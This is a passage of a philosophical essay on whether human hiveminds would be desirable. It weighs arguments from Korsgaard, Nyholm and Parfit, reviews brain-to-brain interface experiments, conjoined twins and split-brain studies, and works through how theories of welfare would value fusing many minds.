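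Korsgaard adds that someone who deliberates can't just wait to see which of her desires is strongest. She has to regard herself as the one who chooses among them, for reasons she accepts. This need also connects her to her future, because careers, friendships and even healthy habits take years, and she has to count on her later self to carry on with them. Korsgaard thinks each of us is one person because we have one life to lead, which reverses the usual explanation.

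She doesn't claim that only human bodies can be agents. She compares a person to a state, which exists once the people in a territory have adopted a way to settle conflicts and make decisions together. A nation, in her sense, is only a people with a shared history. By this comparison, a group that shared every taste and pain but had no way of reaching decisions would be like a nation without a state, and would need something like a constitution before it could act as a single agent.

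Tim Christie reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Danaher and Petersen quote him as saying that human beings are separate organisms, not parts of a superorganism like an ant colony, and he argues that morality has to fit this fact. His example of a Borg-like society supports the point, because a species whose members were not naturally separate would probably have a very different morality. Separateness is therefore morally important even if Parfit is right that it is metaphysically shallow.

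Christie's thought experiment is a better objection to Parfit than to hiveminds. If morality depends on the nature of the creatures who live by it, a hivemind would need its own morality, and human morality would give no grounds for calling it worse. But the thought experiment does show that anyone who recommends a hivemind by appealing to human values such as intimacy and altruism has to explain why those values would still apply once people had become a different kind of creature.

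### Four answers to Korsgaard and Christie

Danaher and Petersen reply that humans are already more like bees than Christie allows. They argue that people have built "hives of culture" in which no individual has a good picture of the final result, and that better communication makes these hives tighter. Large companies and scientific fields do fit this description. But each employee still has one body and has to decide whether to get up for work, so the example doesn't weaken Korsgaard's argument.

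Another objection is that some people, such as Strawson and the Buddhists who deny the self, don't feel tied to individualism. Korsgaard has a good reply, because people need the unity she describes whether or not they feel it. However Strawson experiences himself, he can't walk to the library and stay at home at the same time. He has also published a series of essays about his short-lived selves, and he couldn't have finished them without continuing work he had begun earlier.

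Their most important answer is about technology. Korsgaard and Christie both accept that the unity of a human body is necessary only under present conditions. Korsgaard discusses Thomas Nagel's idea of "series-persons", people whose society copies them into new matter every year after they turn thirty. She thinks a series-person would be one person despite having many bodies, because it could carry out plans and keep up relationships. But she says such possibilities are "neither here nor there", since people have to act with the bodies they have now.

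Each side is right about its own question. People deciding what to do this afternoon can't appeal to bodies that nobody has built, but anyone asking whether a future hivemind would be good can assume that the technology exists, and Korsgaard gives no reason to think that agents of another size would be worse. However, her explanation of why ordinary people need unity doesn't extend to people joined by a brain link. The two halves of a brain must agree because they share one pair of legs, while two people with linked brains can disagree and walk in different directions. Merging into one agent would therefore be a choice, at least until rivals or circumstances forced it on them.

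Finally, Danaher and Petersen suggest that a hivemind may itself be an individual, just one larger than a human body. They cite the philosopher Carol Rovane, who has long argued that groups can be persons. If so, people who care about individualism would lose little, because its values "simply get transferred to the super-individual".

Some values could move across in this way, since a hivemind could make plans, take responsibility, keep its word and develop a character. Values that depend on having many individuals could not. If ten thousand people became one, the result could have Korsgaard's unity of agency, but it would have far fewer of Mill's independent centres of improvement and none of Aristotle's friendships between citizens. It could recover some of this if it had other hiveminds to argue with and befriend. So this answer works much better for a world of many medium-sized hiveminds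 than for a single one containing everybody.

The answer also weakens their argument that individualism makes people partial to themselves and that a hivemind would cure this. If a hivemind is a larger individual with an individual's usual attachments, it may be partial to itself too. They would need to explain how it could keep the values of individualism and still escape the faults.

Philosophers who write about personal identity often imagine mad surgeons who alter a patient's memories or character. Korsgaard suspects that the patient seems to become someone else largely because the change comes from outside. A person who takes a drug to become braver, because she sincerely wants to be brave, can remain the same person even if she becomes very different. By this standard, someone who gradually and deliberately opened her mind to a group might survive changes that would end her if the group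 imposed them. It is less clear that her own disappearance could count as her doing, since nobody would be left for the change to belong to.

### Nyholm's doubts about fusing minds

The philosopher Sven Nyholm took the sceptical side in his 2021 debate with Danaher on merging minds. He questioned whether fusion is a coherent idea, whether openness to new values shows anything about it, and whether the goods people hope to get from it require two people.

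The doubt about coherence is easiest to see with complete fusion. Suppose Anna and Ben fuse into one person, Cass. If Anna and Ben are both Cass, then Anna is Ben, but they were two people the day before. If only Anna is Cass, something must explain why Ben isn't, and if they contributed equally, nothing does. So Cass is probably a third person, in which case neither Anna nor Ben has survived. This is the reverse of Parfit's puzzle about fission, in which one person splits into two.

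In partial fusion, people would share some experiences. Danaher and Petersen acknowledge that some people regard experiences as necessarily private, which would make sharing one "possibly even incoherent". If a device gave Ben a headache exactly like Anna's, there would be two similar headaches, and it isn't obvious what more it would take for them to share a single headache.

Neither difficulty shows that fusion is impossible. Danaher and Petersen treat merging as a matter of degree, so they don't need a moment at which two people become one. They also cite Paul Churchland's suggestion that the two halves of a brain are already separate systems that have learned to communicate over a very fast connection, and that halves of different brains could learn to do the same. If that is right, every normal adult is an example of successful fusion. But the halves of one brain grew up together, and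 neither ever had a separate life. The example makes a merged mind seem possible, but it doesn't show that two people who have already lived separate lives could survive becoming one.

As for openness, the history of moral change should make people doubt new enthusiasms as much as old convictions. Someone newly excited about eugenics in 1900 should have remembered how often moral opinion had gone wrong. Danaher and Petersen call their openness argument a warm-up, meant to widen what readers will imagine, not to prove that a hivemind would be desirable. The case for a hivemind therefore has to rest on the goods they describe, which are the subject of Nyholm's last doubt.

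Love, gratitude, forgiveness and trust, at least in their ordinary forms, require more than one person, whereas someone entirely alone can have pleasure, health and knowledge. Ben can forgive Anna only if she wronged him and they are different people. Aristotle made a related point when he said that people love what is their own and the only one they have, which is why he expected little from a father with a thousand sons. He also thought that the lovers in a speech in Plato's *Symposium*, who wish to grow together into one, were wishing for something that would destroy one or both of them.

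Danaher and Petersen reply that a broad hivemind keeps its members distinct, and that no way of life preserves every good. The first reply is sound as long as the members do stay distinct. The second is fair in general, but they recommend hiveminds partly because merging would perfect intimacy. If complete merger ended intimacy, they could not justify that loss by appealing to intimacy, and the case for the narrow hivemind would have to rest on the other goods.

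### A future with more than one person in it

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he would be more willing to accept AIs as humanity's successors if, among other things, there were "clearly multiple distinct individuals". He thought AI seemed on track for this in 2024, when millions of copies of the same model were already running. But he wasn't sure that many copies working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind.

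He was discussing AI systems and stated the preference without arguing for it. Human hiveminds might be different, since their members would bring human memories and attachments. But he also speculated that if art and music come mostly from a drive to signal, or to show others what one is like, then beings with a different relationship to individuality might not make any, and this would apply to human hiveminds too.

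A hivemind that contained everyone would have nobody to impress, but people write poems they never show anybody, and a mathematician can enjoy a proof alone. Even if rivalry and courtship explain why humans began to make music, they may not explain why humans still enjoy it. The argument from rivalry and courtship gives some reason to expect less art from a solitary hivemind, but hardly any to expect less from a broad one, whose members would have a larger and more attentive audience than any human artist has had.

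### The comparison with communist and nationalist regimes

Another objection is that people have already tried something like a hivemind, with terrible results. Communist regimes and many nationalist and imperial ones put the group before the individual. They sacrificed millions of people, and some wrecked their economies.

Danaher and Petersen reply that these regimes were not trying to create a group mind. Communists wanted to end capitalism and achieve equality and freedom, which mostly benefit individuals. Nationalists wanted an ethnically pure state. Danaher and Petersen blame much of the killing on coercion and on the belief that a few sacrifices were acceptable on the way to utopia. They argue that a hivemind society should not force anyone to join or claim to be the best possible future.

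A Soviet citizen was not part of a hivemind in either of the new senses. He shared no sensations with the Politburo, and he often had to hide his opinions from it. But this makes such regimes a more useful comparison, because they claimed for the group the moral priority it would have in a narrow hivemind while its members were still separate people. A broad hivemind could do the same if its leaders, or the collective agent itself, began to treat the members as if they were already no longer individuals. A ruler could do this without believing in utopia, as long as he believed that the collective's good far outweighed his subjects' complaints.

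Danaher and Petersen also suggest that past attempts may have failed because, without the necessary technology, people could not ignore their own separateness. That explanation would only defend a hivemind that had finished merging, and the gradual path they recommend would keep people partly merged for a long time, perhaps for generations. If separateness made the old regimes so cruel to live under, it would still be there during that time.

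A linked society could be much safer than a dictatorship in one respect. The officials who took grain from Ukrainian villages in the early 1930s did not feel the hunger that followed. In a hivemind with a high degree of phenomenological unity, they would have felt it within days and could not have dismissed reports of it as exaggerated. Planners who knew what millions of people wanted and lacked might also have made fewer economic mistakes.

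But this protection works only if sensations travel up to leaders as easily as orders travel down. Most current brain-to-brain interfaces have a few senders and a few receivers, and nothing in the technology requires everyone to be both. A government could build a link that let its officials read citizens' thoughts without feeling their pain. Those officials would know far more about the villages than Stalin's did, without feeling any more of the suffering there.

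## What brain links, conjoined twins and split brains show

To make officials feel the hunger they caused, a brain link would have to transmit the feeling itself, not just information about it. No experiment has come close to that. But engineers have linked the brains of rats and of people, one pair of twins grew up with connected brains, and surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of some patients' brains. These cases give some evidence about whether a link joins minds or only lets them communicate.

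### Churchland's proposal

More than forty years ago, the philosopher Paul Churchland suggested that two brains could learn to communicate as the two hemispheres of one brain do. The hemispheres communicate through the corpus callosum, a thick cable of nerve fibres, and he proposed an artificial version to connect people.

As Zohny and Savulescu summarise Churchland's idea, surgeons would implant a transducer that turned neural activity into microwaves, and the brain would grow its own connections to the device. A second person's transducer would turn the microwaves back into neural activity. Each brain would learn from experience what the other's signals meant, so nobody would have to decode them. Churchland wondered what this could do for hockey teams and ballet companies, and thought spoken language might die out if everyone had the implant.

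His evidence that hemispheres learn to communicate came from people born without a corpus callosum. They have surprisingly few problems, apparently because their hemispheres learn to use other routes. This supports the idea that brain tissue can adapt to an unusual connection, at least if it has a whole childhood to adapt. But it also suggests that a person can have one mind without a corpus callosum, which makes it less obvious that connecting two brains with one would merge their minds.

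Churchland put the number of fibres at about 200 million. If each can be in one of two states every second, which he considered a very cautious assumption, the cable can carry 200 million bits per second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. The hemispheres may exchange much less information than the cable could carry, since neighbouring fibres often carry similar signals.

Danaher and Petersen quote Churchland's prediction that linked people would understand each other "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally". Churchland doubted that brains contain beliefs and desires at all, in the everyday sense. This is a problem for Danaher and Petersen, because they define rational unity partly as sharing beliefs and desires. If Churchland's linked hockey players had neither, they might coordinate very well and still not fit anywhere on the rational unity axis.

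### BrainNet

Real links between human brains have been far more modest. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes the first, which was tested on six people. A computer detected that one player was imagining a movement and stimulated the part of a second player's brain that controls movement. *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind* (Stocco, Prat and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment a year later in which one person could guess what another was thinking of by asking questions and receiving the answers through a brain link.

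*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018) extended this to three people, who played a simplified Tetris from separate rooms. In each trial, they had to fill a gap at the bottom of the screen by either turning a block upside down or leaving it as it was. Two "senders" could see the gap, but the "receiver", who made the decision, could see only the block.

Each sender had a light on either side of the screen, one flashing 17 times a second for "yes, rotate" and the other 15 times a second for "no". To answer, the sender stared at one of them. The brain's visual area responds at the same frequency as the light, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can detect which frequency is stronger. A computer then sent the answer over the internet to a magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head. For a yes, the coil gave a pulse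 strong enough to make the receiver see a flash of light that wasn't there, while the pulse for a no was too weak to make the receiver see anything.

After one pulse for each sender, the receiver decided what to do and answered using a pair of flashing lights, as the senders had. When the block was halfway down, the senders saw whether the receiver had rotated it and could send a correction before it landed.

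Five groups of three people played 16 trials each. On average, a group got 13 right (81.25%), where guessing would have given about eight. In each group, the software made one sender unreliable by falsifying that person's answer in ten trials. Over the session, the receivers came to follow the reliable sender more closely, though all they knew about the two senders came from the flashes and whether each trial had succeeded.

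Very little information passed between them. Each pulse could carry at most one bit, a yes or no. Allowing for errors, *BrainNet* puts the average at 0.336 bits from a reliable sender and 0.051 from an unreliable one. The computer took ten seconds to read a sender's answer, and safety guidelines for magnetic stimulation required eight seconds between the two pulses. Two bits therefore took at least 18 seconds, while a sender could have said "turn it" over a telephone in under a second. The link's rate was roughly a tenth of a bit per second. On Churchland's estimate, a corpus callosum could carry about two billion times as much.

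Jiang and colleagues say the system could easily take many more senders. But at one pulse every eight seconds, a receiver would need about 13 minutes to get one pulse from each of a hundred senders.

The receiver saw a flash, which meant yes only because the players knew the code. She did not share the senders' view of the gap. The EEG detected which light the sender was looking at, not the thought that the block should turn. BrainNet therefore gives no evidence of phenomenological unity. The players had a common goal and pooled what they knew, which gives them a little rational unity, but no more than three people playing over the phone. Lyreskog and colleagues concede that present tools may produce "technologically connected minds rather than collective minds", and BrainNet fits the first description.

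### Rats with linked brains

Electrodes inside the brain can record and stimulate much more precisely than equipment outside the skull. But scientists have linked human brains using external equipment, for safety and ethical reasons, so most evidence on implanted links comes from animals.

In 2013, Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues connected the brains of rats in pairs (*A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*). A light showed the first rat, the encoder, which of two levers to press. Electrodes recorded activity in its motor cortex as it pressed, and a computer converted the recording into electrical pulses delivered to the motor cortex of the second rat, the decoder. The decoder had no light to guide it, but it had already learned that a long train of pulses meant one lever and a single pulse the other.

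The encoders pressed the correct lever about 96% of the time and the decoders about 64%. When the researchers unplugged the cable, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance. In a second task, the encoder used its whiskers to judge whether an opening was wide or narrow, and the decoders chose correctly 62% of the time. They did equally well when the encoder was in Brazil and the decoder in North Carolina.

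These results are statistically solid, but the effects are small. If both kinds of error were equally common, 64% decoding accuracy would mean that only about 0.06 bits of information were transmitted per trial.

The encoder got extra water whenever the decoder chose correctly, and after the decoder made a mistake, the signal from the encoder's brain became clearer. The influence therefore ran both ways, and Pais-Vieira and colleagues say that the pair had become a more complex system. This is some evidence of coordination, though two musicians also adjust to each other's mistakes. The researchers also found that neurons in the touch area of the decoder's brain responded both to its own whiskers and to signals from the encoder's brain. At more than half of the recording sites analysed, activity differed depending on whether the opening at the encoder's end was wide or narrow. The decoder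 may have felt something like a touch on its whiskers, a strange buzz, or nothing at all. Rats can't report what they feel, and the neurons would probably respond in any of these cases.

Two years later, *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues, 2015) described a four-rat "Brainet". Several of the tasks involved no communication between brains, although the name suggests a single mind. In one, all four rats received the same pulses at the same moment and earned water if the activity of at least three of their brains rose and fell together. They succeeded in 58% of trials, compared with 46% when they received no pulses or water. The paper points out that no neural information passed between the rats in this task.

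In another task, the rats received one of two patterns of pulses, and a computer used their neural activity to identify which one. It was right 61% of the time with single rats and 74% with the group. The computer combined the rats' signals by giving more weight to neurons that had been informative before. People get the same statistical gain from a vote when their errors are independent, and it doesn't require joining minds.

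Information did travel from brain to brain in the memory task. The researchers gave one rat one of two patterns, read it from that rat's brain, passed it to a second rat and then a third, and returned it to the first. The pattern survived all four steps 35% of the time, compared with 6% by chance and 16% when a single rat did all four steps. If each step was equally reliable, each worked about 77% of the time.

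The "weather forecast" was also less impressive than it sounds. A computer turned rising or falling temperature and air pressure into the two patterns, and the rats' brains told them apart. The computer then applied the rule that warmer air with falling pressure makes rain more likely, and gave the rats the result as another pattern to classify. The group got 41% of these sequences right. The rats knew nothing about rain, and Jiang and colleagues observe that the animals didn't know they were collaborating.

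Monkeys have come closer to sharing a task. *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015) reports that monkeys whose combined brain signals moved a virtual arm got better at it by adapting as a group. This joint control of one limb belongs on the rational axis. But the signals went only from the monkeys to the computer, not into another monkey's brain.

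### What interfaces can read and write in 2026

Engineers have become much better at reading from brains than at writing to them. Zohny and Savulescu describe two systems that turn neural signals into sentences, one at 62 words per minute and the other at 78, or around half the speed of ordinary conversation. If a word carries about ten bits, the faster system reads about 13 bits per second. Another decoder, which needs no surgery, uses a brain scanner and an AI language model to reconstruct a story that someone is hearing or imagining. Other systems classify a person's emotions from EEG, but they don't make another person feel those emotions.

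Devices that write information to the brain work best when they go through the senses. Cochlear implants need only a few electrodes because they stimulate the nerve from the ear, and the brain interprets the signals. Links that write directly to another person's brain have sent little more than one bit at a time. A 2021 review, *Direct Communication Between Brains*, found that even links that gave instructions or answered questions transferred only binary information. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (May 2026) still used BrainNet as its example of a brain network and treated an "Internet of Brains" as a future development.

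| Channel | What it carries | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus callosum | Neural activity between hemispheres | 200 million bits per second (Churchland's estimate) |
| Spoken English | Words | Under 500 bits per second (Churchland's estimate) |
| Faster speech decoder | Words, from a brain to a computer | 13 bits per second, at ten bits a word |
| BrainNet | Yes or no, from two senders to one receiver | 0.1 bits per second |

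Such ideas aren't practical yet because nobody can move data into and out of a brain as fast as the corpus callosum carries it between the hemispheres. The four-rat experiments recorded between 15 and 66 neurons at a time. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* expects the next generation of mobile networks to make these ideas practical, but many homes already have a connection of 200 megabits per second, which is Churchland's figure for the corpus callosum.

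Faster interfaces might still only improve communication. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a system that they think a couple could in principle build already. A woman called Sarah wears a headband that recognises the brain activity that goes with "yes", "no" and "I love you", and sends the words to her partner's earpiece in a copy of her voice. An implant under her skin warms her palm when he pictures holding her hand. If Sarah upgraded to a decoder that read 78 words a minute, or even 780, she and her partner would still be two people talking, though they could do it without moving their lips.

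If the companies' brain interfaces work as hoped, they will mostly improve how well machines read brain activity and how well one person can connect to a machine. Someone could have an excellent interface of this kind and be no closer to sharing a mind with another person.

### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins whose brains connect at the thalamus. Their brains developed with the connection in place, much as two hemispheres do, so they never needed an engineer to design a code for it. According to Zohny and Savulescu, each twin can report what the other's eyes see, point to where someone has touched the other's body, and move some limbs that the other's brain controls. Both react at once when one is hurt. When Tatiana eats certain foods that Krista dislikes, Krista is disgusted. The twins also say they can talk to each other silently.

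Some of these claims are better supported than others. Popular accounts of the twins rely heavily on what their family has told journalists, and Zohny and Savulescu mostly don't separate such descriptions from test results. They make an exception for the silent conversation, which they say nobody has tested empirically, as far as they know. A test would be fairly simple in principle. A researcher could show Krista one word from a long list where Tatiana's eyes couldn't see it, prevent the twins from speaking or signalling, and ask Tatiana for the word. But Tatiana might have picked the word up from Krista's vision, so the researcher would also have to ask Krista to make up a word herself, and then ask Tatiana for it.

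Even the best possible test would not solve the puzzle about Anna's and Ben's headaches. When someone pinches Krista and both twins wince, they may share one pain or have two pains with one cause, and either would produce the same wince and words. Zohny and Savulescu mention an argument for real sharing, based on how the brain processes particular contents in particular places. If one patch of brain tissue gives a taste its character, and both twins have access to that patch, it seems odd to insist that there are two tastes. Someone who thinks an experience belongs by definition to a single subject will still say there are two.

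The twins are still the best evidence for a high degree of phenomenological unity, far better than BrainNet, but they are also evidence that it doesn't bring rational unity. Tatiana is willing to eat food that disgusts Krista, so they seem to share the taste but disagree about whether it's pleasant. Danaher and Petersen make a similar point about Chang and Eng Bunker, nineteenth-century conjoined twins who had very different personalities. People whose brains were linked so that they shared every sensation might still disagree as much as they did before.

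The Hogans' case doesn't show whether two adults could achieve the same thing. The twins' brains have always been connected, whereas an adult who linked her brain to somebody else's would start with decades of habits formed without a connection.

### Two minds in one skull?

In the 1960s, surgeons treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum. Michael Gazzaniga, who studied several of these patients with Roger Sperry, recalled in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) that visual information no longer passed between the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left one controls speech. Researchers could therefore question each hemisphere separately.

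In a typical experiment, researchers flashed a word on the left, where only the right hemisphere could see it. The patient said he had seen nothing, but his left hand picked out the object that the word named. If asked why, he might make up a reason. Zohny and Savulescu also describe a boy who was asked what he wanted to be. His left hemisphere chose draftsman and his right chose racing driver.

Sperry, who won a Nobel Prize in 1981, concluded that each hemisphere had its own experiences, which he called "seemingly oblivious to corresponding events in the other hemisphere" (quoted in Corballis, 2010). If he was right, cutting the connection between the hemispheres turned one stream of consciousness into two. That makes it easier to believe that connecting two brains could turn two streams into one, but it doesn't show that it would, because a single stream may need more than a connection.

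Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the two-minds view in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could detect and locate a picture anywhere in the visual field, and often identify it, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. They could do this even when they were confident of having seen the picture, so lucky guesses or unconscious reflexes are unlikely to explain the results. Pinto concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person.

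He was surprised partly because so little information could pass between the hemispheres. In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), he estimated the rate at "perhaps 1 bit per second", which is slower than a conversation but about ten times faster than BrainNet.

Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) think the hemispheres may have been passing each other hints, which they call cross-cueing. For example, the right hemisphere might move the eyes slightly towards an object, and the left might feel the movement and give the answer. Even slow hints could be useful, since saying which of eight places an object is in takes only three bits, or three seconds at Pinto's own rate of one bit per second. Pinto and colleagues replied that this explanation lacked substantive evidence. It is also hard to rule out, because hemispheres that share a body can hardly avoid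 giving each other hints.

The hemispheres might also communicate by other routes. Cronin-Golomb (1984) found that three patients could match pictures across the two sides by meaning, including abstract ideas, if the pictures were shown for long enough. She attributed this to deeper brain connections that the surgery leaves intact. According to Discover, Pinto and colleagues caution that both of their patients had the surgery decades earlier, and that their brains may have reconnected in some way. The consensus among specialists is that there isn't enough evidence to say whether a split brain has one consciousness or two.

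Both answers are a problem for Churchland's proposal. On Pinto's view, consciousness stays whole even when the corpus callosum is cut and almost nothing passes between the hemispheres' cortices. Something else must then hold it together, perhaps the deeper structures or the single body, and two people joined by an artificial cable would share neither. On Sperry's view, the corpus callosum matters, but the hemispheres it normally joins have grown up together around the same deeper structures. The Hogans fit this pattern too, since their brains connect at the thalamus, which is one of those structures. A link between two people's cortices, however fast, may therefore be in the wrong place to unite their consciousness.

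The evidence about rational unity is less disputed. Split-brain patients seem to keep unified control of most of what they do, such as walking, even when their hemispheres hold different information. Korsgaard would expect this of anyone with only one body to act with, and it gives no reason to expect unified control in two people with separate bodies.

### A cortex in common

Sotala and Valpola's exocortex, the artificial extension of the brain's outer layer, might avoid some of these problems. Danaher and Petersen point out that such a device could connect smoothly to two or more brains at once, so that they worked as parts of a single whole. Both brains would do some of their thinking in the exocortex, whereas Churchland's transducer would send signals from one brain to another.

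Suppose Anna and Ben each came to rely on the same artificial region to taste things. When Anna drank coffee, the activity that made it taste of coffee would occur in a region that was as much Ben's as hers. The argument for real sharing in the Hogans' case would then apply to them too. If they stored memories there, Ben could remember Anna's tenth birthday without being told about it, and if they formed plans there, it might be unclear whose plans they were. They could move far along both axes without sending each other any messages.

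Nobody has built anything like this. Cochlear implants show that adults can learn to use an unfamiliar signal from a device, but that is much less than doing part of their thinking in it. If Pinto is right that cutting the connection between cortices doesn't divide a stream of consciousness, an exocortex might also not be deep enough in the brain to unite two. An experiment might begin to answer this by adding a small shared region to two animals' brains and then disconnecting it. If each animal lost skills or memories that its own brain had never held, the link would have been doing more than carrying messages. When the BrainNet players took off their equipment, they lost only the ability to send each other a yes or a no.

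## How much value is lost or gained when many minds become one

Suppose engineers solved these problems and could fuse any number of minds completely. People who agreed on exactly what a fusion had done could still disagree about whether it made the world better, because they disagree about how to add up the value of lives.

### A thousand people become one

Welfare is how good a life is for whoever lives it, and a life with welfare below zero is not worth living. If a thousand people who can each expect welfare of 10 over the rest of their lives fuse into one mind that can expect 500, total welfare falls from 10,000 to 500, while average welfare rises fiftyfold.

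The table shows what several theories of value imply about fusing minds. The last column shows how well off the fused mind would have to be for the fusion to make things neither better nor worse.

| What makes an outcome better | Verdict on this fusion | Break-even welfare of the fused mind |
|---|---|---|
| A higher total | Worse | 10,000 |
| A higher average among those alive afterwards | Better | 10 |
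| A higher average over whole lives, if each person has already had 10 | Worse | 10,020 |
| Being better for someone, if the members cease to exist | Worse | No amount is enough |
| Being better for someone, if every member survives | Better | 10 |
| A higher total in which lives of the same kind count only once | Worse if the lives were of more than 50 kinds | 10 for each kind |

On the total view, fusing a thousand people with a combined welfare of 10,000 into one mind with a welfare of 500 destroys 95% of the welfare. To avoid any loss, the fused mind would have to be a thousand times better off than an ordinary person. That may be less far-fetched than it sounds. Trammell (2024) argues in *Experience size* that one experience can be bigger than another of the same intensity, and so contain more welfare. If fusion pooled a thousand people's experiences into one that was a thousand times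 bigger and just as intense, the total would still be 10,000. A fused mind with a welfare of only 500 would have lost most of the experience that went into it, perhaps because it no longer needed a thousand separate views of the same street.

Anyone who uses the total view to argue against hiveminds has to accept its other implications. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan (2015) imagine a machine that splits a dying patient into two people and leaves both in chronic pain. Each has a life slightly more than half as good as the patient's would have been without it, counting the years before the split as part of both lives. On the total view, the doctor must use the machine, and then use it again on each resulting person, although everyone it produces is worse off than the patient would have been. Someone who finds this absurd needs to explain why a lower total counts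 against fusion if a higher total doesn't justify using the machine.

The average view has its own problem. Suppose the thousand people share their world with another thousand whose welfare is 20, so that the average is 15. If the first thousand then fuse into a mind with welfare of only 5, the average rises to almost 20, even though the fused mind is worse off than any of its members had been. The average rises because the fusion replaces a thousand below-average people with one below-average mind.

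Averaging welfare over whole lives can also reverse the verdict. Suppose each of the original thousand had enjoyed welfare of 10 before the fusion. If they had stayed separate, they would have averaged 20 over their lives. If they cease to exist when they fuse, a thousand people have had 10 each and one new mind has 500, which averages about 10.5. Fusion then lowers the average by nearly half instead of raising it fiftyfold. A defender who appeals to the average therefore has to explain why people stop counting once they have joined.

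### Better for whom?

Many people think that an outcome can't be better unless it is better for someone. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley calls this the Person-Affecting Restriction. Its supporters often add that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If the thousand members cease to exist and the fused mind is someone new, these two claims imply that the fusion is not an improvement. The members lose the rest of their lives, and the fused mind doesn't gain by coming into existence, even if its welfare is a billion.

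If all thousand somehow survive as the fused mind, each gains 490 and the fusion is better for everyone. If only one of them survives, she gains 490 while the other 999 lose 10 each. So on a person-affecting view, nobody can judge the fusion without first settling who survives. Thornley has some sympathy for an argument that this counts decisively against such views: if questions of personal identity are empty, as Parfit thought they could be, obligations can't depend on the answers. His main argument uses fission, the reverse of fusion. He concludes that person-affecting views either abandon the spirit of the person-affecting restriction or face versions of the problems that total views have with creating extra people.

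If Parfit is right that identity is not what matters in survival, each of the thousand might look forward to the fused mind's life almost as if it were her own, and so have a selfish reason to join. Their expected gains add up to 490,000, but they are all counting the same single life, which is worth 500.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a theory on which all thousand people would each have that life. He thought that people who fuse remain distinct persons who share one body, and that people who will later split already share a body before the split. A total view that counted each person separately would then value the fused life at 500,000.

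Briggs and Nolan show what goes wrong with this way of counting. Six people are about to share a pie, and each extra slice gives half as much pleasure as the one before, so equal shares produce the most pleasure. But doctors will split one of the six into a hundred people next week, and on Lewis's theory all hundred already exist and share his body. If he got the whole pie, the other five would lose 160 units of pleasure, but the hundred would gain 3,100. Briggs and Nolan suggest that someone who wants to maximise welfare could avoid this by adding up the welfare of persons at particular times, whoever they later turn out to be. Counted this way, the fused mind's life is worth 500 again.

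### Variety among lives

Someone might value a world for the variety of lives in it. A crude version of this view counts lives of the same kind only once. If a thousand people with lives worth 10 each fused into one mind with a life worth 500, the effect would depend on how varied their lives had been. If they were copies of one person living the same life, they would count for 10 in total, and fusing them would raise the value of the world to 500. If all their lives were different, they would count for 10,000. The fusion is an improvement only if there were fewer than 50 kinds of life among them.

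This view is easy to confuse with a claim about how many experiences there are. A commenter in the online discussion *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks whether people who care less about an extra copy think two identical minds have only one experience between them, or two experiences, the second of which adds less value. Only people who give the second answer value variety.

On a variety view, the first few hiveminds could also be good and later ones bad. If a thousand of the world's eight billion people fused, the world would lose hardly any variety and would gain a kind of life that nobody has lived before. But each further hivemind would add less variety, while ordinary lives would become rarer.

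### One headache or two

Partial merging makes the total value harder to calculate, because an experience that two people share could count once or twice. Suppose Anna's private experiences are worth 20, Ben's are worth 30, and they share a headache worth −8. The total is 42 if the headache counts once and 34 if it counts twice.

Perhaps the two minds have two headaches that are exactly alike, in which case both clearly count. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in identical states have two experiences. If they had only one, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world. On that view, if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, nobody could ever add pain by hurting anyone, because every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already.

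Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wires. Someone splits every part of the computer lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation, so that each half carries the same signals as before. The insulation stops current that is blocked in one half from flowing through the other, so each half could now respond to different inputs on its own. Bostrom concludes that the second stream of experience appears once the halves can respond independently, even if they never do anything different.

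Running this procedure backwards gives a simple case of fusion. Two identical minds, each with welfare of 10, run side by side until someone removes the insulation between them. Neither feels any change, but on Bostrom's reasoning, the two streams of experience have become one and total welfare has fallen from 20 to 10. He also argues that partial insulation could produce a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78. If that applies to Anna and Ben, the correct total might be *a* + *b* + 1.78*s*.

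His argument is about exact copies, and he sets aside whether two people could share a single experience. But his test suggests a way to count experiences in linked brains. If the activity behind Anna's headache could change while the activity behind Ben's stayed the same, they probably have two headaches. If one patch of tissue produces the headache for both, they may have only one.

Arnold Zuboff holds the more radical view that all conscious life belongs to one person. If he is right, fusion can't reduce the number of persons. In *One self* (1990), he imagines that you and your duplicate gradually exchange all the parts of your bodies. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that you were in both places all along. Bostrom replies that, whatever happens to the persons, there are two streams of experience throughout the exchange.

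### Counting a shared experience

Even if Anna and Ben share a single headache, we still have to decide whether to count it once or twice. The philosophers Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo distinguish counting the states that people feel from counting the subjects who feel them, and find that intuition supports each method in some cases.

In one thought experiment, two friends share only the sensations of a single left hand. Someone hits that hand with a hammer, and both friends are in severe pain. If a doctor counted this as one pain, she might give her scarce painkillers to two unconnected people in moderate pain instead, which seems unfair.

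The other case depends on a theory that each person is a cloud of overlapping conscious beings. A body would still be conscious if it lost any one cell, so perhaps the rest of the body, without that cell, is already a conscious being, and likewise for every other cell. On this theory, a large man contains many more conscious beings than a small one, but hitting the large man's hand with a hammer doesn't seem much worse.

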